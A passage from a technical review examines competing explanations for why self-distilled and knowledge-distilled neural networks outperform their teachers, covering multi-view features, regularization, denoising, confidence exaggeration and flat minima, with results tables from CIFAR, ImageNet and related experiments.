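Allen-Zhu and Li also tested ensembles on the Gaussian-like data described earlier, which have no multi-view structure. Their theory predicts that averaging will not help on these data. Under a rival view, averaging helps because each network overfits in its own way, so it should help here too, particularly when some labels are wrong.

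The ensembles were hardly better than the best of their ten members, but the choice of baseline matters more here than in the kernel experiment. In one setting with 10% label noise, the ensemble scored 67.7%, which was 4.3 points below the best network (72.0%) but 1.9 points above the average of the ten (65.8%).

Allen-Zhu and Li report the average accuracy of the individual networks separately. For one architecture, a four-layer residual network, the ensemble beats its average member by about 0.4 points on clean labels and 1.4 points with 10% label noise across the datasets with uniformly sampled inputs, taken together. On CIFAR-100, ensembles of ResNets gained 3 to 5 points. The clean-label result supports the theory. The noisy-label result shows that averaging also removes some noise, which their comparison with the best single network doesn't show.

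These experiments test ensembles, not self-distillation itself. Takanami and colleagues found that self-distillation did improve linear classifiers trained on noisy Gaussian data, so it can correct wrong labels without multiple views or different random initializations.

### Do real images have several views?

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the theory's premise by training new networks on the output of an early block of a trained ResNet. This output has many channels, each responding to a different pattern in the image. They divided the channels of a ResNet-28-4 into eight groups and trained one network on each group. If images contain several features that are each enough to classify them, a network should do nearly as well with one group as with all the channels.

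On CIFAR-100, average accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 76.9%. The accuracy of the eight-network ensemble fell from 82.6% to 82.2%, but this is weaker evidence because the networks together still had access to every channel. Accuracy fell more for the narrower ResNet-28-2, from 76.1% to 70.8%.

Other researchers have found similar redundancy in images, so the premise looks sound, at least for photographs. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* uses heat maps of the image regions behind a network's decisions as evidence. *Minimal Sufficient Views* reports that the regions it extracted from different cat images often showed the eyes, even though it analyzed each image separately.

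### Ensembles of distilled networks

The multi-view theory also predicts that averaging several students of one ensemble will bring little benefit. The denoising explanation predicts a smaller benefit too, because the students share the same, less noisy targets and have less noise of their own to average out. Allen-Zhu and Li averaged ten such students.

| Network, CIFAR-100 | One network | Ensemble of ten | One student of the ensemble | Ensemble of ten students |
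|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 78.94% | 80.35% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 73.57% | 75.60% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 79.43% | 81.56% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 83.75% | 84.87% |

Averaging helped much less the second time, as both accounts predict. Allen-Zhu and Li write that the second ensemble is no more accurate than the first. It was more accurate in 4 of their 12 comparisons, but by at most 0.18 points, so the claim is nearly right. The experiment supports the multi-view theory, but no more than it supports denoising.

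### Ensembles of two to nine teachers

Pham and colleagues trained ResNet18 and VGG16 students on CIFAR-10 with teachers that were ensembles of two to nine networks of the same architecture. The multi-view theory predicts that students will improve as the ensemble grows, quickly at first and then more slowly, because the chance that every member misses a feature halves with each added network. But the statistical account of Menon and colleagues also predicts an improvement, because averaging more networks gives better class probabilities.

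The students did improve with larger ensembles, but Pham and colleagues count the experiment against the theory because the ensemble was always more accurate than its student. This objection is weak because the gap contradicts the theorem's claim that the student learns every feature, and the theorem describes an idealized network trained on unusual soft labels. Allen-Zhu and Li's own students also usually fell short of their ensembles, by an amount they describe as moderate. The result is consistent with a theory in which the student learns many, but not all, of the ensemble's features.

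A second experiment used born-again ensembles, an idea from Furlanello and colleagues, which average a teacher's predictions with those of the students from successive rounds. In the multi-view theory, students inherit features from their teachers, so these networks should overlap more than independently trained ones, and their average should be less accurate than that of an ordinary ensemble. Pham and colleagues found this at every stage, and the gap narrowed when students were trained with less weight on the teacher's predictions. They present the result as practical advice to train ordinary ensembles instead, but it also fits the multi-view theory, which they criticize, and any other account in which students come to resemble their teachers.

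### Three rounds of self-distillation

Pham and colleagues' main test extends the multi-view theory beyond a single round. If every student adds new features to its teacher's, accuracy should rise with each round. The regularization account predicts that accuracy will rise and then fall if the teacher begins with slightly too little regularization. According to *Rethinking Self-Distillation*, extra rounds help mainly when labels are noisy, so on this view they should help little on CIFAR-10.

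Pham and colleagues ran three rounds at three mixing weights and included the original labels in the loss each time. The table shows the mean accuracy of three runs.

| Network | Augmentation | ξ | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | no | 0.2 | 95.57% | 95.74% | 95.55% | 95.62% |
| ResNet18 | no | 0.5 | 95.57% | 95.84% | 95.60% | 95.59% |
| ResNet18 | no | 0.8 | 95.57% | 95.80% | 95.58% | 95.62% |
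| VGG16 | no | 0.2 | 94.39% | 94.38% | 94.35% | 94.30% |
| VGG16 | no | 0.5 | 94.39% | 94.50% | 94.26% | 94.16% |
| VGG16 | no | 0.8 | 94.39% | 94.45% | 94.25% | 94.25% |
| ResNet18 | yes | 0.2 | 97.15% | 97.28% | 97.38% | 97.43% |
| ResNet18 | yes | 0.5 | 97.15% | 97.40% | 97.36% | 97.38% |
| ResNet18 | yes | 0.8 | 97.15% | 97.24% | 97.39% | 97.44% |
| VGG16 | yes | 0.2 | 96.19% | 96.36% | 96.42% | 96.37% |
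| VGG16 | yes | 0.5 | 96.19% | 96.49% | 96.36% | 96.39% |
| VGG16 | yes | 0.8 | 96.19% | 96.36% | 96.33% | 96.29% |

The first round of self-distillation improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 settings, but accuracy rose in every round in only two of them. Pham and colleagues conclude that the multi-view hypothesis might not fully explain self-distillation.

Most single steps in the table are too small to interpret. With three runs and standard deviations near 0.1, the difference between two means has a standard error of about 0.08 points. If students pick up only half of their teacher's extra features, as in the earlier calculation, the second round should add a quarter of the first round's gain. For ResNet18 without augmentation at $\xi = 0.5$, that would be about 0.07 points, which is too little to detect, so flat accuracy after the first round would not count against the theory.

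All six settings without augmentation lost accuracy in the second round, by 0.19 points on average, which is unlikely to be chance. After three rounds, the students were on average slightly worse than their teachers. The pattern was similar on SVHN, where the teacher scored 95.23% and the successive students scored 95.94%, 95.67% and 95.17%. A theory in which features only accumulate can't explain these declines.

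The decline therefore contradicts the theory when extended to many rounds. The theorem covers one round, and Allen-Zhu and Li had mentioned that further rounds add very little. They could still be right about where the first gain comes from if something else reduces accuracy later.

The regularization account doesn't explain the decline well either. In kernel regression with a fixed mixing weight and penalty, let $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the factors of the teacher and the first two students along a direction with shrinkage factor $s$. The formula for repeated rounds gives

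$$b_1 - b_2 = \xi s\,(b_0 - b_1)$$

The second round thus shrinks each direction by at most $\xi$ times as much as the first. At $\xi = 0.2$, it should have an effect of the same sign and at most a fifth the size. ResNet18 without augmentation instead gained 0.17 points in the first round and lost 0.19 in the second. Shrinkage under a fixed kernel is unlikely to produce such a reversal. Pareek and colleagues obtained their large gains from repeated rounds by choosing a separate weight for each round, whereas this experiment used the same weight throughout.

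Augmentation made a bigger difference than the mixing weight. With augmentation, the students were on average 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 points better than the teacher after one, two and three rounds. Without it, the average differences were +0.14, −0.05 and −0.06 points. This is surprising if self-distillation works by regularizing, because augmentation also regularizes and should leave less for self-distillation to do. A possible reason is that a teacher trained on augmented images fits its labels less closely, so its soft labels differ more from the hard ones. In a TinyImageNet experiment by Mason-Williams and colleagues, augmentation lowered a teacher's training accuracy from 99.98% to 84%, and students matched their teacher's predictions much more closely than they did without augmentation.

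### Students that start from their teacher's initial weights

The multi-view theory depends on the teacher and student starting from independent random weights. Mason-Williams and colleagues removed that independence by giving both networks the same starting weights and changing only the order of the training examples. They compared the student with a control network that had the same starting weights but was trained on the labels, and with students trained on uniform soft labels.

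The multi-view theory predicts little gain when the student starts from the same initial weights as its teacher. Real soft labels should beat uniform ones if dark knowledge matters, but should do only about as well if soft labels are mainly a regularizer. All results in the table use the same teacher, and each is the average of ten runs at the best of three mixing weights (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9).

| Task | Control | Self-distilled | Uniform soft labels |
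|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 60.5% | 60.5% | 60.7% |
| TinyImageNet, augmentation | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| SpeechCommands (spoken words) | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| UrbanSound8K (city noises) | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% |

Uniform labels did better every time, as they did on SVHN, but they need the right weight. On augmented TinyImageNet, accuracy with uniform labels fell to 40.0% at $\xi = 0.9$, while real soft labels gave between 64.2% and 64.4% at all three weights.

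The results favor regularization, but the comparison puts dark knowledge at a disadvantage. The temperature was 1 throughout, and the TinyImageNet teacher without augmentation had fitted its training labels almost perfectly, so its soft labels were nearly hard. When Zhang and Sabuncu raised the temperature until both kinds of label were equally soft, real soft labels did better than uniform ones.

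The shared initialization of teacher and student may also have mattered. With it, self-distillation gained at most 0.4 points on TinyImageNet, while experiments with independent initializations often report gains of 1.5 to 2 points on CIFAR-100. The multi-view theory would predict this difference, but the studies also differ in temperature, dataset and network. The gain of 1.7 points on SpeechCommands, also with a shared initialization, counts against the theory, unless a new order of examples was enough to change which features the student learned.

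### A design that would separate the accounts

None of these experiments varies the proposed causes independently. A cleaner design would cross four factors, each at two levels, which gives 16 conditions:

- **Label noise:** the original labels, or the same labels with 30% replaced at random.
- **Starting weights:** independent for teacher and student, or shared, with the same order of examples.
- **Penalty:** a standard weight decay for both models, or values tuned on correctly labeled validation images.
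- **Teacher's labels:** hard, or soft at a tuned temperature.

The outcome is the student's gain over a label-trained control with the same starting weights, training time and effort spent on tuning. The accounts predict different changes in this gain:

| Account | More label noise | Shared start | Tuned penalty | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularization | larger gain | no change | most of the gain disappears | most of the gain disappears |
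| Denoising | much larger gain, from near zero | no change | smaller gain | gain remains if the teacher overrules wrong labels |
| Different features | little change | gain disappears | gain remains | gain disappears |
| Dark knowledge | little change | gain remains | gain remains | gain disappears |

The most informative condition has clean labels, soft targets, a tuned regularization penalty, and independent initializations for teacher and student. The regularization and denoising explanations predict little gain there. If a gain remains, repeating the experiment with a shared initialization would show whether it depends on different features or on dark knowledge. The table omits flat minima because they could accompany any of these mechanisms, so they would have to be measured in every condition.

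In ridge regression, the best teacher for distillation often has a different penalty from the most accurate teacher. In preliminary searches, Takanami and colleagues found that the best schedule began with a very strong penalty and then dropped it to zero. Experimenters should therefore tune the two penalties together and compare the best student with the best label-trained network, regardless of which teacher trained that student.

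Besides changing the features, sharing the teacher's starting weights draws the student towards the teacher's solution, as the calculation for subliminal learning showed. The student might therefore gain less simply because it copies the teacher more closely. Measuring how often the two models agree would help to detect this. Adding a condition with the same starting weights but a new order of examples would show how much the order contributes.

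Two more controls would help interpret the results. The first would shuffle the probabilities of the wrong classes to test whether any remaining dark-knowledge effect depends on which classes are similar. The second would train some students on the original labels first and then on the teacher's predictions, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem, because a student trained only on predictions may never learn features of its own.

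CIFAR-100 is a better benchmark for these experiments than CIFAR-10 because the gains are larger. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points and ten runs per condition, the difference between the gains in two conditions would have a standard error of about 0.19 points, small enough to detect whether a gain of 1.5 to 2 points disappears. With three runs, the standard error would be 0.35 points. The 16 conditions need 160 students, plus the teachers, controls and tuning runs. This is feasible, since Mason-Williams and colleagues trained more than 4,000 networks for their study.

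## Measurements of how far students depart from their teachers

A student can be more accurate than its teacher only if the two sometimes disagree. Suppose that on 1,000 test items the student corrects 30 of the teacher's errors and makes 15 new ones. It gets 15 more items right than the teacher, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. The two models disagree on those 45 items, plus any that both get wrong in different ways.

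A student that corrected 120 errors and added 105 would gain the same 1.5 points as one that corrected 30 and added 15, but its gain would be less reliable. The standard error from the choice of test items is roughly the square root of the total number of errors corrected and added. That is 15 items for the first student and 6.7 for the second. The first student's net gain is also 15 items, so it could easily be chance.

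### How closely students match

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured fidelity, or how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's. Their main measure was the share of test items on which both models predict the same class. They also used the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models assign to all the classes.

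Agreement between two models is hard to interpret because it depends on their accuracies. Even unrelated models with accuracies of 75% and 95% agree on at least 70% of items, while models with accuracies of 55% and 95% can agree on at most 60%. Stanton and colleagues therefore added a control, a second student distilled in the same way from a different teacher. In their augmentation experiments, the control often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did.

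The main experiments used pure distillation, so the original labels could not cause the students to depart from their teachers. The students had the same architecture as a single teacher network.

| Benchmark | Teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | one network | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | ensemble of five | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
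| ImageNet | one network | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | ensemble of five | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

On ImageNet, the self-distilled student disagreed with its teacher on 14.5% of images and was half a point more accurate. IMDB has only two classes, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree, and we can calculate from the table how many errors the student corrected and added. Per 1,000 reviews, it corrected about 73 and added about 63. The added errors don't fit the idealized multi-view theorem well, because a student that kept all its teacher's features and added more should make few new errors.

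A student can copy its teacher closely in easy cases. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on 200 MNIST digits, then distilled it into one with the same architecture, using the full MNIST training set and hundreds of thousands of other handwritten characters. The two networks made the same prediction on over 99% of test images, and the student was no more accurate than its teacher.

With ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, adding computer-generated images to the student's training set raised its agreement with the teacher, but agreement stayed below 80% and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, higher agreement came with slightly higher accuracy. Copying the teacher more closely helps when the teacher is much better than the student would be on its own, which is not the case in self-distillation.

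### Why students fail to match

Stanton and colleagues tried many ways to raise agreement between student and teacher, mostly with ensembles as teachers. With an ensemble of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher, the best augmentation, which blends pairs of images, gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. Deeper students gained at most 2 or 3 points of agreement. Training students on images that the teacher had not trained on also raised agreement a little, but students trained on the teacher's own images were more accurate.

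They then checked agreement on the images the students had trained on. A ResNet-20 student matched an identical teacher on only 79% of them after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. A perfect solution certainly existed, namely the teacher's own weights. To see whether training could find it, they started students part of the way there:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

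Training settled on a worse solution when $\lambda$ was 0.25 or below, but at 0.375 the student reached nearly 100% agreement with its teacher. Stanton and colleagues conclude that optimization is the main obstacle, because gradient descent gets stuck before it reaches the teacher's solution.

This is convincing for ResNet-20 but doesn't cover every case. With ordinary augmentation, ResNet-56 students agreed almost perfectly with their teachers on the training images but still disagreed with them on many test images. Stanton and colleagues describe a trade-off in which extra training images specify the teacher's behavior better but make it harder for the student to match.

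They also gave ResNet-20 students their teacher's initial weights. Test agreement with the teacher was 77.1%, against 77.2% for students given new random weights, and accuracy did not change noticeably. Sharing initial weights therefore did not make these students copy the teacher more closely, which was one worry about using shared weights to test the multi-view theory. That theory predicts that distillation improves accuracy less when student and teacher share initial weights, so the unchanged accuracy counts against it.

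### Exaggerated confidence

Average agreement gives no information about the direction in which students depart. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, compared the two models item by item. They took the probability $p$ that each model gave to the teacher's top class and converted it to

$$\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. They then plotted the student's value against the teacher's. In most settings, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence: where the teacher was unsure, the student was even less sure, or where the teacher was confident, the student was more so.

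To measure this on images, they fitted a line to the quarter on which the teacher was least confident. A slope above 1 means the student's confidence falls faster than the teacher's. The table shows their slopes for self-distillation alongside the gains in test accuracy.

| Benchmark and network | Slope, training images | Slope, test images | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.22 | 1.37 | 1.65 |
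| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet | 0.80 | 1.22 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56, other settings | 1.25 | 1.31 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56, 20% wrong labels | 1.55 | 1.19 | 2.9 |
| TinyImageNet, MobileNet | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.53 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 1.20 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.27 | 1.22 | 0.00 |
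| ImageNet, distilled in second half only | 1.26 | 1.24 | −1.05 |
| ImageNet, distilled in first half only | 1.38 | 1.37 | 0.40 |

Every slope on test images is above 1. On training images, the pattern is missing for both CIFAR-10 networks and for MobileNet on CIFAR-100. It is also less regular for text. On four text benchmarks, the students of RoBERTa language models departed from their teachers in both directions where the teacher was unsure, and were often more confident than the teacher where the teacher was confident. Nagarajan and colleagues found no clear pattern in four settings where teacher and student differed in size.

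Some of the pattern on test images may come from measuring the probability of the teacher's top class. When a teacher is unsure, which class comes top is partly luck, and almost any other network would tend to give that class less probability. Consistent with this, the exaggeration on test images became much weaker, and sometimes disappeared, when measured on the correct class instead. The training images are better evidence because the teacher's top class there is nearly always the label.

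Two later papers give partial support. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that language-model students matched their teacher where the students were confident and were less confident than the teacher elsewhere, more so with larger teachers. But the paper groups predictions by the student's confidence, and selecting cases where one model's confidence is low tends to make the other's look high. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that the departure depends on the teacher. On CIFAR-100, with blended images, the student of an overconfident ResNet was better calibrated than its teacher (its confidence was closer to its accuracy), while the student of a well-calibrated teacher stayed close to that teacher.

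### The order in which gradient descent learns

Nagarajan and colleagues explain the exaggeration by the tendency of gradient descent to fit strong eigendirections first. In linear regression, a student trained on the teacher's predictions multiplies two of the fractions from the discussion of early stopping, where $d$ is the eigenvalue and $\tau$ the length of a run:

$$\big(1-e^{-d\,\tau_{\text{student}}}\big)\big(1-e^{-d\,\tau_{\text{teacher}}}\big)$$

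They prove that if the student and teacher have fitted a strong direction equally well, the student has fitted any weaker direction less. For example, with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1 and two training runs of length 3, the student keeps 90.3% along the strong direction and 6.7% along the weak one. A single run on the labels that also keeps 90.3% along the strong direction keeps 20.8% along the weak one.

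The effect depends on stopping the student early, because with unlimited training the first bracket goes to 1 and the student becomes identical to the teacher. But in real networks, the exaggeration persisted after more than twice the usual training on CIFAR-100. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that even this was too short, or that the student was stuck in a local optimum, which would fit Stanton and colleagues' result.

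Researchers tracked the first-layer weights of small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 along randomly chosen pairs of eigenvectors. In nearly every pair, the student's weights favored the stronger direction more than the teacher's did. Results for the second layer of the CIFAR-10 network were mixed.

Experiments with wrong labels connect these departures to accuracy. In a simple model trained on MNIST with 25% wrong labels, removing the weak directions quickly destroyed the fit to the mislabeled images but not to the others. On CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels, the teacher had low confidence on the mislabeled training images, and the student had even less. This student had the largest accuracy gain in the table.

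Students depart from their teachers in the way the regularization proofs predict, and those proofs also predict that students neglect weak directions. In the dog photo example from the section on wrong labels, the student is less confident than its teacher. With three wrong labels out of ten, the teacher gives its top class 58% on the mislabeled photos and 82% on the others, while the student gives those same classes 41.2% and 74.8%. On the $\phi$ scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 1.21, which is close to the measured test slopes, though a match this close is luck. Dang and colleagues describe such a student as trading confidence for accuracy.

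The match is only partial. In the dog example, confidence also falls on the easy photos, but many text students and the ResNet students on TinyImageNet became more confident than their teachers on easy items. Shrinkage reduces the overall size of the predictions, so it doesn't readily explain a widespread rise in confidence.

### Agreement and accuracy in recent studies

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured disagreement in their experiments with shared starting weights. These are the results for TinyImageNet with augmentation.

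| Training targets | Mixing weight ξ | Disagreement with teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0 | 19.6% | 64.0% |
| Teacher's predictions and labels | 0.1 | 18.8% | 64.3% |
| Teacher's predictions and labels | 0.5 | 15.4% | 64.4% |
| Teacher's predictions and labels | 0.9 | 13.6% | 64.2% |
| Uniform soft labels and labels | 0.5 | 24.0% | 65.7% |

More weight on the teacher brought the student closer to it without making the student more accurate, and the most accurate network in the table disagreed with the teacher most. At $\xi = 0.9$, agreement with the teacher rose by about 12 points over the controls on items the teacher got wrong but, judging from the overall figures, by only 2 or 3 points on items it got right. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because independent networks already agree on most of the items that one of them gets right. The difference still limits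 the student's gain in accuracy, because the student doesn't correct the errors it copies.

Lanzillotta and colleagues found the opposite relationship when they gave students less data than the teacher. Students that agreed more with the teacher gained more over networks trained on labels. With about a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training images, a network trained on labels reached 35.4% accuracy, while a distilled student reached 60.8%. The teacher had trained on all the images and was far more accurate than either, so copying it was useful. Agreement never reached 100%, including when the teacher was smaller than the student.

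*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports no significant correlation between a student's accuracy on mathematics tasks and its agreement with the teacher. The students were language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, distilled from larger models.

### Whether the departure causes the gain

Exaggerated confidence can't improve accuracy by itself. Multiplying all of a model's logits by a positive constant changes its confidence but not its top class for any item. Accuracy can improve only if some top classes change, and Nagarajan and colleagues found that some of these changes corrected the teacher's errors while others added new ones. The items on which students lost confidence included both kinds, since they were roughly the items that the teacher, the student or both got wrong.

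The size of the exaggeration doesn't predict the gain in accuracy. Across the 11 rows of the image table, the correlation between test slope and gain is very close to zero, but the rows differ in dataset and network, so there could still be a relationship within any one setting. Only one of the six students self-distilled on text gained accuracy. It was trained on IMDB and had the lowest slope of the six (0.38), although Nagarajan and colleagues say the slope fails to capture a clear exaggeration in that case.

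Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. Training time, temperature and label noise can each change both the student's confidence and its accuracy. Denoising and stronger regularization would also produce much the same departures, so observing them can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Nagarajan and colleagues came closer to a causal test by changing the loss halfway through training. Switching from labels to distillation introduced the exaggeration, and switching back to labels reduced it, so the distillation loss causes it. The switch back to labels reduced the exaggeration on both CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 and raised it above that of pure distillation on TinyImageNet.

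They attribute the difference to how well the teacher fits its training labels. The CIFAR-100 teacher fitted nearly all of them, while the TinyImageNet teacher failed to fit more than 1% and the ImageNet teacher 22%. In a direct test on CIFAR-100, distillation helped when the teacher had fitted the whole training set and hurt when it had fitted only half. A teacher that has not yet learned some useful directions passes on too little of them, and the student weakens them further.

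## Measurements of flatness around teacher and student solutions

Pham and colleagues suggested that a self-distilled student is more accurate than its teacher because it converges to a flatter minimum. To test this, they examined how the training loss changes around each model's weights.

### Three measures of sharpness

Sharpness is the opposite of flatness. Most measures of it use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Moving a small distance $\delta$ away from a minimum along an eigenvector raises the loss by about $\lambda\delta^2/2$. This leads to three common measures:

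- The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. Within a distance $\rho$ of the minimum, the loss rises by at most about $\rho^2\lambda_{\max}/2$.
- The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, or the total curvature.
- The noise test adds random noise to every weight and records how much the loss rises. For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average rise is about $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace.

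A model with a single weight $w$ and loss $w^2$ has a flatter minimum than one with loss $25w^2$, though both minima are at zero. The second derivatives are 2 and 50, and with only one weight, each is both the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weight at the minimum raises the loss by 0.01 on average in the flat model and by 0.25 in the sharp one.

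With many weights, $\lambda_{\max}$ and the trace can rank two solutions differently. A solution with a curvature of 0.1 in each of a thousand directions has a $\lambda_{\max}$ of 0.1 and a trace of 100. A solution with a curvature of 50 in a single direction and zero in the rest has a value of 50 for both, so it is sharper by $\lambda_{\max}$ but flatter by the trace.

### Why flat minima might generalize

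One argument is that the test loss is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the shift is 0.1 in the one-weight example, the test loss at the trained weight is 0.01 above its minimum in the flat model and 0.25 above it in the sharp one.

Another argument is that the flat model is simpler. To keep the loss within 0.01 of its minimum, we have to specify the flat model's weight to within 0.1 and the sharp model's to within 0.02, so the sharp model's weight takes about 2.3 more bits to describe. A model with a shorter description has less room to memorize chance patterns in the training set.

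Some theorems also link flatness to generalization. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) proves an upper bound on the gap between a student's training and test loss. The bound depends partly on how flat the loss is around the teacher, but it doesn't explain why a student would end up in a flatter region than its teacher.

### Measurements of self-distilled students

Pham and colleagues estimated the trace, $\lambda_{\max}$ and the distribution of eigenvalues for ResNet18 and VGG16. On CIFAR-10, the first student had a lower trace and $\lambda_{\max}$ than its teacher, and its eigenvalues were more concentrated around zero. Pham and colleagues also plotted the loss around ResNet20 networks without skip connections, and the surface was visibly less steep for the students than for the teacher.

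In later rounds, the trace and $\lambda_{\max}$ only fluctuated around the first student's values. Pham and colleagues take this as support for their account, since accuracy also stopped rising. But without augmentation, the second-round students lost most or all of the first round's accuracy gain, even though they were still flatter than the teacher.

They give most of the curvature values only as plots. The exception is a ResNet18 on SVHN, where the numbers don't support the account:

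| Model | Accuracy | Trace | λmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.23% | 197.5 | 9.2 |
| Round 1 | 95.94% | 205.8 | 11.2 |
| Round 2 | 95.67% | 98.6 | 8.3 |
| Round 3 | 95.17% | 271.7 | 12.9 |

The first student is the most accurate model and is sharper than its teacher by both measures. The second has half the teacher's trace but is less accurate than the first. The third is the sharpest and the least accurate, as the account predicts. The flatter model is more accurate in four of the six pairs, compared with three expected by chance. The table has no error bars, so the 4% difference in trace between the teacher and the first student may be noise. Even so, the table gives no evidence that the gain of 0.71 points came from a flatter minimum.

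Augmentation is another exception. Teachers trained with it had a higher trace and $\lambda_{\max}$ than teachers trained without it, but were 1.6 points more accurate for ResNet18 and 1.8 points more accurate for VGG16.

### Comparison with an optimizer that seeks flatness

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for flat minima directly. It minimizes the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

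$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(w+\delta)$$

At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Pham and colleagues trained both networks with SAM on CIFAR-10. The table compares SAM with their best student across all rounds and mixing weights.

| Network | Augmentation | Teacher | Best student | SAM |
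|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | no | 95.57% | 95.84% | 96.25% |
| VGG16 | no | 94.39% | 94.50% | 95.02% |
| ResNet18 | yes | 97.15% | 97.44% | 97.42% |
| VGG16 | yes | 96.19% | 96.49% | 96.61% |

Pham and colleagues found that the students were flatter than the SAM networks by their measures, a result they call surprising. Yet without augmentation, SAM raised ResNet18's accuracy by 0.68 points, while the best student gained only 0.27. If lower curvature were the main reason for both gains, the students should have gained more than SAM. So either SAM also improves accuracy in some other way, or the trace and $\lambda_{\max}$ don't capture the kind of flatness that matters.

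Other work on SAM makes both explanations plausible. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) finds that the flatter minima SAM reaches don't always generalize better. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) identifies cases where some of the flattest solutions generalize poorly, but SAM still finds ones that generalize well. SAM also controls the loss at a finite distance from the weights, whereas the Hessian describes the loss only very close to them.

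Flatness could still play a part in self-distillation, because a student could gain a little from it while SAM gains more from something else. The comparison also doesn't show that SAM is better in general, since the best ResNet18 student and the SAM network were equally accurate with augmentation.

### Noise tests and loss landscapes

The earliest evidence comes from a different method, also called self-distillation. In *Be Your Own Teacher*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019) divided a single network into four sections and attached a classifier to each. The three shallower classifiers learned from the labels and from the deepest classifier, which learned only from the labels. All four classifiers trained together, without a previously trained teacher.

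Zhang and colleagues trained two ResNet18s on CIFAR-100, one with self-distillation and one without, and added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to their weights. Training accuracy stayed very high in the self-distilled network but dropped severely in the other. They conclude that self-distillation finds flatter minima.

However, the extra classifiers, rather than distillation, may explain the tolerance to noise. The ordinary network reached 77.09% test accuracy and the self-distilled one 78.64%. A network with the extra classifiers but no distillation achieved 83% of that gain, reaching 78.38%, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run the noise test on it. They also found that continuing to train the deepest classifier in the ordinary way raised accuracy by another 0.3 to 0.7 points, and they asked whether the flat minimum was really ideal.

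Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *DOT*, plotted loss landscapes for students with larger teachers, such as a MobileNetV2 trained by a ResNet18 on TinyImageNet. To compare the distilled students fairly with label-trained baselines, they plotted the loss on the original labels for both. The distilled students had flatter landscapes but a higher training loss. They then gave the distillation gradients more momentum, so that these gradients dominated training. This lowered both the label loss and the distillation loss, and the students had flatter landscapes and higher accuracy. Convergence and flatness improved together, so we can't tell which of them raised accuracy.

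Distillation doesn't always produce a flatter solution. In *SPRKD* (2026), a student that copied a weak teacher almost perfectly had a Hessian trace of 408, compared with 71 for a control network, and did not surpass its teacher. The student hadn't reached a minimum of the task loss, though, so its trace isn't strictly comparable with that of a fully trained network.

### Sharpness can change while the function stays the same

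*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) raised a basic objection to flatness measures. In a network with ReLU activations, we can multiply one layer's weights by a positive number and divide the next layer's by the same number. This changes the curvature of the loss but leaves every prediction the same.

The smallest example is a model with two weights that predicts $w_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_1x)$ and is trained on one example, with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. With the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$, any pair of positive weights with $w_1w_2 = 1$ is a minimum, and the Hessian there has the eigenvalues 0 and $w_1^2+w_2^2$. Its trace is 2 for weights of 1 and 1 and 100.01 for weights of 10 and 0.1, although the two models give the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum of such a network with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum that is arbitrarily sharp,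 so a good solution doesn't have to be flat.

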